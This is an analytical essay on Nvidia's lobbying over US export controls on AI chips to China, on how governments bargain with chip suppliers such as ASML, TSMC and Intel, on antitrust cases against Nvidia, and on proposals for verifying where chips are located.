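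Huang's access to Trump probably gives Nvidia more influence than its lobbyists do, and most of it would not appear in lobbying disclosures. He negotiated two licences with the president in person. *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (Barber, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Trump took Huang to Beijing, and that Nvidia pledged $25 million to the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. That is five times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump telephoned Huang twice during his short absence from Nvidia in November 2026, and Vice President Vance offered to have administration officials reassure the board about Huang's return.

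None of this proves that Trump exchanged a policy for a donation. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees have opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia. It would be useful to compare how officials treated other companies that wanted to sell advanced chips to China, but the only clear public case is AMD, which did about as well as Nvidia. Either Huang's access made little difference to licensing decisions, or AMD benefited from it too.

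### The argument about dependence

Nvidia argues that if Chinese developers can't buy its chips, they will buy from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Those companies would then have the customers and revenue to improve their chips, and programmers would write software for them. By this argument, China would eventually have a complete alternative to American hardware, which it could also sell abroad. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, the United States keeps the revenue, along with leverage it could use in a crisis. Huang said in May 2025 that American restrictions had already cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market nearly in half.

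Jensen Huang argued in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also said that the United States should always have the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, which is close to the stated aim of the GAIN AI Act. When Senator Jim Banks asked at the hearing how he could favour a policy that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting, Huang said he did not recall the comment.

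In Saari's version of the argument, a Chinese company stays with Nvidia as long as *G* + *T* > *R*, where *G* is what it gains from the better performance of Nvidia's chips, *T* is the cost of moving its software to Chinese ones, and *R* is the cost it attaches to the risk of relying on an American supplier. Suppose *G* is $30 million, *T* is $20 million and *R* is $40 million, so the company stays. If export controls leave only weaker chips on offer and *G* falls to $10 million, it switches. On this reasoning, as Chinese chips improve, officials should keep raising the limit on what Nvidia can sell so that *G* + *T* stays above *R*.

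The same inequality shows a weakness in the strategy of keeping a rival dependent, which is that it is hard to defend in public without warning the rival. In July 2025 Lutnick described the H20 on television as a fourth-rate chip and talked of getting the Chinese addicted to American technology. A remark like that raises *R*. If *R* rose from $40 million to $60 million, the company in the example would switch even though the chips had not changed. Saari thinks this is roughly why the H20 deal failed.

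Critics of the sales argue that AI matters for military and economic power, that American companies control the best chips, and that each one sold to China strengthens a competitor that cannot yet make enough of its own. The Chinese government has been trying to build a self-sufficient chip industry since 2014 and has kept its companies working towards one whether or not Nvidia was selling. Its policy of sharing commercial technology with the military also makes it hard to keep civilian chips in civilian use. At the hearing, Scott said of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years raising profits at the expense of national security, and asked why the government had let him. Some former officials also object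 that this administration has started to bargain with China over security controls, which earlier ones refused to do.

Much of the disagreement is about how many Chinese chips each American chip displaces. If Nvidia sells China chips with a total performance of *I*, and Chinese makers sell *sI* less as a result, China's computing power grows by (1 − *s*)*I*. For example, if Nvidia sells the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and *s* is 0.2, China gains the equivalent of 80,000. The sales reduce China's computing power only if *s* is greater than 1.

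In the short run *s* is probably small. Some experts think high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output, and a company that can't make enough chips to meet demand loses few sales to imports. Over five or ten years *s* could be much larger, if the lost customers would have helped Huawei improve. Nvidia's argument therefore depends on the long-run effect being large and the intervening years mattering less. That is more plausible if the contest lasts decades, but someone who expects the most important developments in AI within the next few years should side with the critics. Nvidia profits from the sales whether or not its argument is right, so its support for the argument is not evidence that it is right.

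### How much of this was Nvidia's doing?

The strongest rival explanation for the H20 reversal is the trade negotiation over rare earths. China dominates the supply of these metals and the magnets made from them, and it restricted exports in 2025 during the tariff dispute. In July, BIS lifted its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American firms. BIS also reportedly held back other controls while the talks continued. Lutnick said in July that the H20 was part of the same negotiation. The design-software companies had their licence requirement lifted without paying a share of revenue, so trade talks were evidently enough to reverse at least one chip control.

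But trade talks alone don't easily explain why Trump chose the H20 as a concession to China. The Chinese government was reportedly pressing for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would have helped Huawei compete with Nvidia, and it soon told its companies not to buy the H20. The concession was much more valuable to Nvidia than to China. The talks probably made officials willing to relax some control, and Nvidia's campaign helped to determine which one.

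The rare-earth explanation is weaker for the H200 decision. Trump and Xi Jinping had already agreed a truce at the end of October 2025, under which China suspended its newest limits on rare earths for a year. Trump may have wanted to protect the truce, but he was no longer trying to end an immediate shortage.

Some officials may have agreed with Nvidia anyway. Lutnick's remark about addiction is a cruder version of the dependence argument, which would have appealed to an administration that wanted to promote American technology abroad even without Nvidia's lobbying. But Huang had been making the argument to these officials and others for months, and Saari thinks Nvidia succeeded in getting it to the highest levels of government. If he is right, the officials' beliefs are partly a result of the lobbying, and an analyst who treats them as a separate cause will underestimate Nvidia's influence.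 There is no public record of what Trump or Lutnick thought before Huang spoke to them.

Nvidia's defeats help to narrow the possibilities. The company could not prevent the controls of 2022 and 2023, or the H20 order, which the Trump administration issued. It has not won permission to sell Blackwell chips in China, and it did not stop the November 2026 rule. It won in Congress in 2025 with White House support. A year later, with a much larger lobbying operation than it had in 2022, it could not persuade Scott to withhold the approval that the measures needed. The scandal surely contributed to his decision, although the AI OVERWATCH Act had been in the bill since July. The GAIN AI Act also survived for months in 2025 before negotiators removed it, so the 2026 measures could still be removed.

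The pattern suggests that Nvidia's influence depends heavily on the president and is greatest when he can act alone and already has some reason to agree. It looks weakest when officials or legislators see a threat to national security that they can't trade for something else. This means the limit on chip performance depends partly on what the supplier does, at least while the president alone can change it.

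The investigations may produce more evidence. The House transcript has already revealed how Huang and Trump arrived at 25 percent, which no lobbying disclosure would have shown. The Senate Banking Committee wants Lutnick to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he declines. Lutnick spoke regularly to Teter while helping to decide what China and Nvidia would get, so he should know better than almost anyone whether the government would have licensed the H20 without Nvidia's campaign.

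## How far can governments constrain a supplier?

Governments have blocked sales that ASML, TSMC and Nvidia wanted to make, and all three companies complied. Governments have usually needed money, threats or both to get a supplier to build a factory or stay in a country. China has also limited Nvidia's sales by keeping out most of the chips that the US government licensed for sale there.

### The argument that states decide

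A sceptic can accept that Nvidia lobbies hard and still leave it out of a model of AI governance. Companies must apply for export licences from the government, which can prosecute anyone who exports without one. After American officials banned one of its chips, Nvidia designed another, which it stopped selling when they banned that too. Any company that wanted profit and feared prosecution would have done much the same, so an analyst can predict what the supplier will do from the rules and prices alone.

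Nvidia's successes also fit this account, since it got its H20 and H200 licences because a president chose to grant them. Lobbying helps shape a state's preferences, but so do voters, generals and trade unions, and models of world politics rarely include each of these groups as a player.

The argument works best when a government wants a company to stop doing something, and less well when the government wants something only the company can provide.

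### The company at the chokepoint

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known theoretical basis for this argument. It treats the world economy as a set of networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than anyone else. Hubs grow because newcomers prefer to join where others already are, and because a service such as a payment system becomes more useful as more people use it. A challenger therefore needs many users to switch at once, and the same difficulty helps keep programmers on CUDA.

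A state with authority over a hub can cut an adversary off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or collect information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks send each other payment messages. After the September 11 attacks, American agencies used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, according to Lawfare, the United States and Europe "coerced SWIFT to act as a chokepoint" against Iranian banks.

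Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs both jurisdiction over a hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could both watch and block financial messages. American agencies could demand information from internet companies, but the United States had no institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet.

In this theory, companies build hubs to make money and "inadvertently" give states a means of coercion. States with the right powers can then "oblige hub actors" to help. A company such as ASML or Nvidia would be the instrument, and governments would make the important choices. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea more broadly, as an "actor" exploiting its place in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage". That definition could also cover a company that uses the chokepoint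 for its own benefit.

Even SWIFT negotiated the terms of its cooperation. The New York Times reported in 2006 that SWIFT's executives had tried to withdraw from the American programme in 2003, and agreed to continue only after senior officials accepted tighter controls on searches. Chip companies have also held back information that the government requested. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked them for data on inventories, orders and customers, and hinted that it could compel them to answer. TSMC replied but left out confidential details about its customers.

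### Telling a bargain from obedience

A government that has the power to stop a company may still depend on it. Nvidia reported operating income of about $64 billion for the quarter to July 2026. At the federal rate of 21 percent, the tax on that would be roughly $13 billion, or $54 billion over a year at the same pace. The US government collected about $450 billion in income tax from all corporations in fiscal 2025. Nvidia will owe less because of deductions and lower rates on some foreign income, but it is still a very large taxpayer. Officials also rely on it for technical knowledge and for much of the American lead in AI hardware.

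Richardson and colleagues similarly argue that a government's actual control over data centres its own companies run abroad also depends on enforcement power, other countries' claims and "company cooperation".

Even a government with unlimited legal power might therefore prefer to bargain. Suppose a ban on certain sales is worth 10 to a government in security and costs it 4 in tax and growth, for a net gain of 6. The ban costs the supplier 12. A ban on half the sales would leave the government with 3 and cost the supplier 6. If the supplier also builds a factory worth 5 to the government, at a cost to itself of 5, the government gets 8 and the supplier loses 11. Both do better than under the full ban, although the government could impose it at any time. (The numbers are invented.)

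If a company simply obeys, we would expect the final rule to match what officials first demanded, and the company to get nothing in return. If the two sides bargain, we would expect officials to soften or delay the demand, or pay for compliance, and the company to be able to refuse some requests without punishment. Comparing companies is especially useful, because under bargaining the ones that are harder to replace should get better terms. These signs can mislead, because governments delay rules for many reasons and officials who expect a refusal may never make the demand.

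Nvidia has bargained with Washington over the price of its export licences. Trump reportedly demanded half of the revenue from its chip sales in China, and the share fell to a quarter after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a counter-offer.

### ASML and the Dutch government

In 2018, the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters later reported that American officials had lobbied the Dutch at the highest level to stop the sale. The licence expired in mid-2019 without renewal, and ASML never delivered the machine.

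The next dispute was over deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory prints each layer in several passes. The United States restricted chip-making tools in October 2022 and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. ASML wanted to keep selling these machines, and its chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, argued that China would develop its own if it could not buy them. The Dutch began requiring licences for the better models in September 2023 and added two older ones, the 1970i and 1980i, a year later.

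ASML's Chinese business grew for much of the roughly six years between the first American lobbying and that last step. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024, according to the company's annual reports. Chinese customers were buying the machines they could still get, partly to stock up before the rules tightened. ASML could not sell its most advanced machines to China, but it had several very profitable years selling the others.

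Governments may have done most of the bargaining that seems to have slowed the export controls. Dutch ministers insisted on making their own assessment of the risks, and they had to coordinate with Japan. No public evidence shows that ASML's objections changed a date or exempted any of its machine models, and the company seems to have complied with the controls after protesting.

ASML did much better when it asked for help at home. In early 2024 it warned that it might have to expand abroad because of housing and electricity shortages around Eindhoven and proposed limits on skilled migrants. In March the cabinet promised €2.5 billion for the region's housing, transport, training and power grid, in a plan code-named Beethoven. In return it expected companies to keep their headquarters in the Netherlands. This was clearly bargaining, since ASML could credibly threaten to invest elsewhere and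 the government paid to keep it. ASML's success did not carry over to exports, and a new cabinet tightened the export rules less than six months later.

### TSMC between Washington and Taipei

The US government can restrict TSMC's sales because the company's factories use American equipment, and US export rules cover certain chips that foreign companies make with it. In May 2020 it used this power to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, which had accounted for about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue the year before. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and ended shipments that September. Its revenue still grew by about a quarter in 2020, because other customers wanted the factory capacity. Since complying cost TSMC little, the case is weak evidence of how it would respond to a restriction that cost it more.

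Getting TSMC to build in the United States took much more effort. The company announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona in May 2020 and had raised its plans to $65 billion by April 2024, when the Biden administration offered up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. TSMC raised the total to $165 billion in March 2025. Trump had been threatening tariffs on chips, and said in April that he had told TSMC it would pay a tax of up to 100 percent if it did not build in the country. TSMC also had commercial reasons to build there, since Apple, Nvidia and many of its other large customers are American.

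American officials cannot simply order TSMC to build factories in the United States, so they offer tariff exemptions in exchange. Under the trade agreement that the United States and Taiwan reached in January 2026, a Taiwanese chipmaker that is building an American factory can import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the special tariffs on chips. A factory planned for 20,000 wafers a month would earn an exemption for 50,000 a month during construction.

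Taiwan's government, by contrast, wants TSMC to keep its newest manufacturing processes at home, and it reviews the company's large foreign investments. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that American factories make half of the chips Americans need and Taiwan make the other half. Taiwan's vice premier rejected the idea. Answering to two governments limits TSMC's freedom, but it can also help the company, because Taipei may turn down an American request that TSMC would find awkward to refuse itself.

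### The American stake in Intel

In early 2025, according to press reports, the Trump administration also wanted TSMC to help run the factories of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker. That April, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors the company was not discussing a joint venture with anyone.

The government then became a shareholder in Intel. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met him four days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government a stake of just under 10 percent. The government bought 433.3 million shares for about $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each, which was below the market price. The money came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received, so the government was in effect asking for shares in return for money it had previously offered as a subsidy.

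Under the deal, the government gave up its rights to reclaim earlier grants to Intel and to share in profits from the projects they supported. It also took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The stake therefore does not give the government full control of Intel, and a model that includes the American government but not Intel would leave out some of Intel's aims. The stake does, however, give the government a financial interest in one of TSMC's competitors.

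Comparing Intel with TSMC gives the best evidence of bargaining in any of these cases. Both companies had been promised grants under the same law. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that TSMC executives had discussed giving their grants back if the government asked for shares, and that officials did not plan to ask for shares from companies that were increasing their American investments. TSMC kept its subsidy without giving up shares. Intel had worse alternatives, having lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and could not easily give up its grant.

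### China's limits on buying Nvidia chips

Nvidia's experience in China shows that a supplier can have its own government's permission to sell a chip and still sell very few. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 in 2025, Chinese officials questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) reported total revenue of $57 billion for the quarter to October 2025. VectorShift's summary of the call puts H20 sales at about $50 million of that and attributes the lack of large orders to geopolitics and Chinese competition.

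The same thing happened to the H200 on a larger scale. House committee records show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but mark the chips "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

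That summer, China began to allow some H200 imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies could install those chips in foreign data centres, but since November many of these data centres have also needed an American licence.

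About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two anonymous sources cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Weak demand does not explain the backlog, since at the end of October a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use the H200 only for training and to run finished models on Chinese chips.

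Two weeks later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. (Hopper is the generation that includes the H200, so these were not only weaker chips, as Faisal's account suggests.) Spread over the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, that is only $4,000 each, far less than an H200 costs, so Nvidia cannot have recorded most of them as sales in that quarter. In August the company had assumed it would sell no data-centre compute to China that quarter. This was more than the usual caution in company forecasts, because Nvidia did not control the outcome.

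Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason for stopping H200 sales to China. The chips stuck in Hong Kong suggest Nvidia saw little point in sending more. But Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day after Washington issued new export rules, and the same day Nvidia created a board committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia may have been trying to calm its critics in Congress by giving up sales that were already nearly impossible. If so, it was acting strategically, and an analyst who looked only at the export rules would not have predicted the halt.

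Nvidia does not appear to have bargained successfully with Beijing. Chinese companies' need for chips can explain China's partial opening, and there is no sign that Nvidia offered anything in return. Nvidia has instead adapted by selling a weaker card, the RTX Pro 5500. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of them, with a combined list price above $35 billion. These orders could replace the lost H200 sales many times over, but Beijing could block them too. In September 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to stop ordering a similar card.

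A home government can need a supplier in ways that a rival government does not. When Huang resigned in November, Trump intervened on his behalf. BFM Bourse's *Nvidia : Aucune enquête formelle du ministère américain sur Jensen Huang* reports that the Justice Department had opened no formal investigation of Huang before that.

### Competition cases

Competition authorities have stopped Nvidia once, when it tried to buy Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in most smartphones. Nvidia agreed to the $40 billion deal in 2020. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it in December 2021, while British and European officials were also investigating, and Nvidia gave up two months later. More recent cases have not produced a comparable result.

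| Authority | Concern | Latest reported stage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Treatment of customers that use rival chips, the Groq deal and the purchase of Hugging Face | Still investigating in October 2026 | None |
| European Commission | Purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares GPUs between users | Approval in December 2024 | None |
| French competition authority | Possible abuse in the market for graphics chips | Almost complete in July 2026 | None |
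| Chinese market regulator | Breach of the conditions for buying Mellanox | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025 | No penalty with the finding |

US scrutiny of Nvidia is growing. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reports that the Department of Justice is reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which runs a website where many developers share models and data, while its older investigation of Nvidia's wider practices continues. Officials want to know whether the $12.9 billion deal would let Nvidia control a key point of distribution for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's support for neoclouds that buy its chips may also expose it to a lawsuit.

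The Groq inquiry bears most directly on whether Nvidia anticipates what governments will do. Companies must notify American authorities of large acquisitions and wait before completing them, but a non-exclusive licence like the one Nvidia took from Groq generally doesn't require this. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, says officials are examining whether Nvidia chose that form to avoid a review. If it did, Nvidia got around the regulator before the regulator had made any demand. A strategic model is meant to predict this kind of response, which would be neither obedience nor bargaining.

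French antitrust officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the authority had still not ruled almost three years later. The authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Nvidia's revenue was about $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, so the maximum fine would be around $21.6 billion, or one month of its recent profit. An order to change Nvidia's contracts could matter more than the fine.

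The Chinese case is partly about diplomacy, and the Chinese and American governments were evidently bargaining over it. China approved the Mellanox purchase in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, which American export controls have since made difficult. China's regulator announced its preliminary finding in September 2025, during trade talks between the two countries in Madrid. After Trump and Xi agreed to a truce that autumn, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

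### What competition law cannot reach

*Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on chokepoints, argues that competition authorities have the least power where markets are most concentrated. Lithography, packaging and gallium refining are all under foreign or state control. A merger review cannot make a second company build extreme-ultraviolet machines, so governments turn to export controls and subsidies.

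The paper is right about creating competitors but goes too far on jurisdiction. Authorities often review deals between foreign companies that sell in their markets. In 2015 Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, an American and a Japanese maker of chip-making tools, abandoned a merger because the US Justice Department objected. In 2018 Qualcomm, an American chip company, dropped its purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because China had not approved it. ASML's position is harder to change because it has no close rival that regulators could protect. Regulators could punish the company for abusing that position, but their countries' chip industries would still need its machines.

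The argument also applies much less to Nvidia, which is an American company in a highly concentrated market. The Justice Department could sue it over exclusive dealing or bundling, and a court could order it to change those practices. AMD, Google and Amazon already make alternatives, so such an order could help existing competitors grow. The main obstacles are the years a case takes and the government's interest in Nvidia's success.

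## Can a supplier be relied on to police the use of its chips?

Governments need Nvidia's help to check where its accelerators are, because only the designer can build a reliable proof of identity into each chip. But they have good reasons not to rely on Nvidia alone. It can lose sales when it finds a smuggler among its customers, and in the best-documented case it stopped selling to a suspect company only after American officials had asked for its records.

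Many proposals for governing AI assume that chip designers will help. A government might want to register every advanced chip, confirm which country it is in, prevent certain uses, or check that another country is honoring an agreement to limit large training runs. Of these, location checks are closest to becoming law.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds must have come from within 150*t* kilometres. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, so the realistic limit is closer to 100*t* kilometres.

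Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 900 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because light would need more than 17 milliseconds to get there and back. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. This works well for export controls, since an honest owner wants to show that a chip is near an approved site. But a busy network also delays replies, so a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has smuggled the chip.

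The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance. If a smuggler could copy the secret key onto an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer could answer in place of a chip in China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore stresses that the method must withstand owners with a strong motive to give false locations.

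A government or a contractor could run the landmarks, but the designer has to put a key in each chip, make it hard to extract, vouch for which key belongs to which chip, and write the firmware (the built-in software) that responds to the landmarks. An outsider could attach a tracking device to a server instead, but a smuggler who found the device could remove it.

In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways of locating chips by their accuracy and by how well officials could verify, secure and repeat the checks. It favours this timing method, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Inspections alone become expensive as the number of chips grows. CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that the method's shortcomings have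 received too little attention.

### Why a supplier might not look very hard

Suppose a server maker orders chips for a customer that the supplier suspects of smuggling. Let *q* be the probability that the customer will divert the chips, *p* the probability that officials find out if it does, and *F* the penalty the supplier then pays. Let *M* be the supplier's profit on the order and *r* the fraction of that profit it could not recover by selling the chips to someone else. A supplier that cares only about money refuses the order if *qpF* > *rM*.

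In an invented example, an order is worth $1 billion at a margin of 75 percent, so the profit *M* is $750 million. There is a 50 percent chance that the customer will divert the chips, and officials catch one diversion in ten. If nobody else wants the chips, the supplier refuses the order only if the penalty exceeds $15 billion. If there is a shortage and the supplier can recover 90 percent of the profit from other buyers, the threshold falls to $1.5 billion.

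Turning away suspicious customers costs Nvidia little while it is short of chips, which it expects to be until at least January 2028. Its incentive to be careful will probably weaken once supply catches up. Nvidia also has a longer-term reason not to mind some diversion, because smuggled chips keep Chinese programmers using CUDA. But diversion can bring political as well as legal penalties, and a scandal may lead Congress to restrict far more sales than the smugglers accounted for.

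Suppliers also have a legal reason not to track their chips. Many export rules depend on what the exporter knows, and officials may struggle to prove that an exporter's ignorance was deliberate. A supplier that installs a good tracking system may discover that a large customer has moved its chips, and must then stop selling to that customer or risk prosecution.

Officials are poorly placed to track where chips end up. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. Nvidia, by contrast, knows which server makers bought its chips and visits some of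 the data centres that use them.

Nvidia also knows much more than officials do about what its chips can do. In March 2026 its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed a bill on chip tracking and called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The account therefore rests on the word of Foster, who wants the bill to pass. If he is right, legislators heard a more pessimistic view in public than Nvidia's staff held.

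### Kill switches and backdoors

Foster's first plan went beyond tracking. Reuters reported in 2025 that he wanted regulators to write rules to stop chips from starting up if their owners lacked the necessary export licence. This would be a kill switch, since it would let someone other than the owner disable the chip.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded to such ideas on the company's blog in August 2025, writing that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that hospitals, banks and other essential services depend on the chips, and that a permanent control built into the hardware would give hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Reber did not object to software that lets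 owners find or disable their own devices, like the software on many phones, because the owner chooses to use it.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in the H20, and any sign that Washington could switch off the chips would have made Chinese customers more reluctant to buy them. That doesn't make the security argument wrong, since anyone who stole the means to operate a kill switch could shut down data centres around the world.

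The argument is weaker against location checks. An attacker who broke into the landmarks could learn roughly where chips were or falsify the results, but could not turn the chips off. The extra firmware might contain mistakes that attackers could exploit, though so might any feature Nvidia adds. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the tracking bill, says that the software would not reveal which models a chip was training or what data it was processing, and that companies already collect more intrusive information, such as chips' power use and temperature.

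Location checks could still lead to stronger controls. IAPS's paper suggests that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places, once designers have built the necessary features. A legislator who wants only location checks could reassure Nvidia and its customers by forbidding those features in the same law.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight House members from both parties introduced a House version on 15 May. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the original bill required advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export and exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

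By November 2026 the draft allowed three ways of tracking chips: inspections of data centres, statements by the companies themselves, and location signals from the chips. A company that wanted to learn as little as possible would prefer statements, and a smuggler would be willing to sign a false one. CSET recommends starting with a similar choice of methods so that companies can test them, but wants BIS to be able to require the best ones later.

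The House included the act in its final version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH acts. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), published on 9 December, predicted that Congress would pass the package within days. It attributed much of the recent support to Huang's testimony and to doubts about whether Nvidia's leaders had complied with export law.

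### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It is free, and Nvidia has published the code. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia promoted it as a way for customers to see all their GPUs in one place, monitor their condition and check cryptographically that they are genuine. The software can also estimate where the GPUs are. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it does this from server readings and communication delays, so it uses some of the same physics as the method CSET recommends.

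Customers could originally choose whether to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. The announcement came eleven days after the new rule on remote access took effect and three days before Huang appeared in the Senate. Nvidia also created a chief compliance officer role and said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

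At that point the software covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Amazon alone agreed in August to install another 2 million. American cloud companies are exempt from the new requirement, which is reasonable if most diversion happens in South-East Asia. But a trading company that buys servers to resell is not a neocloud, so it could fall outside the requirement too.

The software sends its readings to a portal that Nvidia hosts, where customers can see them. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to prove the identity and location of their chips "for BIS audits". BIS therefore depends on the customer or Nvidia to show it the data, unless it arranges its own access. CSET instead recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest.

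Honest customers have a reason to accept the software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt it if that helped customers get approval for their chips. If most honest customers do the same, a refusal becomes a useful warning sign. A smuggler could agree to install the software and then disconnect the chips, so the software's value depends largely on how Nvidia responds when a chip stops reporting, and on whether Nvidia tells BIS.

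### What happened at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region, though it usually got the chips through server makers (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*).

The US Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024 and formally asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company in May 2025. That month, Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026.

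Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but accounts of the date differ. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that American authorities dated it to June. Huang told senators it was July. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House committees it was October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Huang said Megaspeed had been unwilling to let Nvidia's compliance staff look inside some boxes during a visit.

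All three dates fall after the government's request for records. Nvidia's own visit may have prompted the decision, but nothing public suggests that the company would have acted as soon without the investigation. The government was slow too, since it had been looking into Megaspeed for about a year by then. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged how the Commerce Department handled the case.

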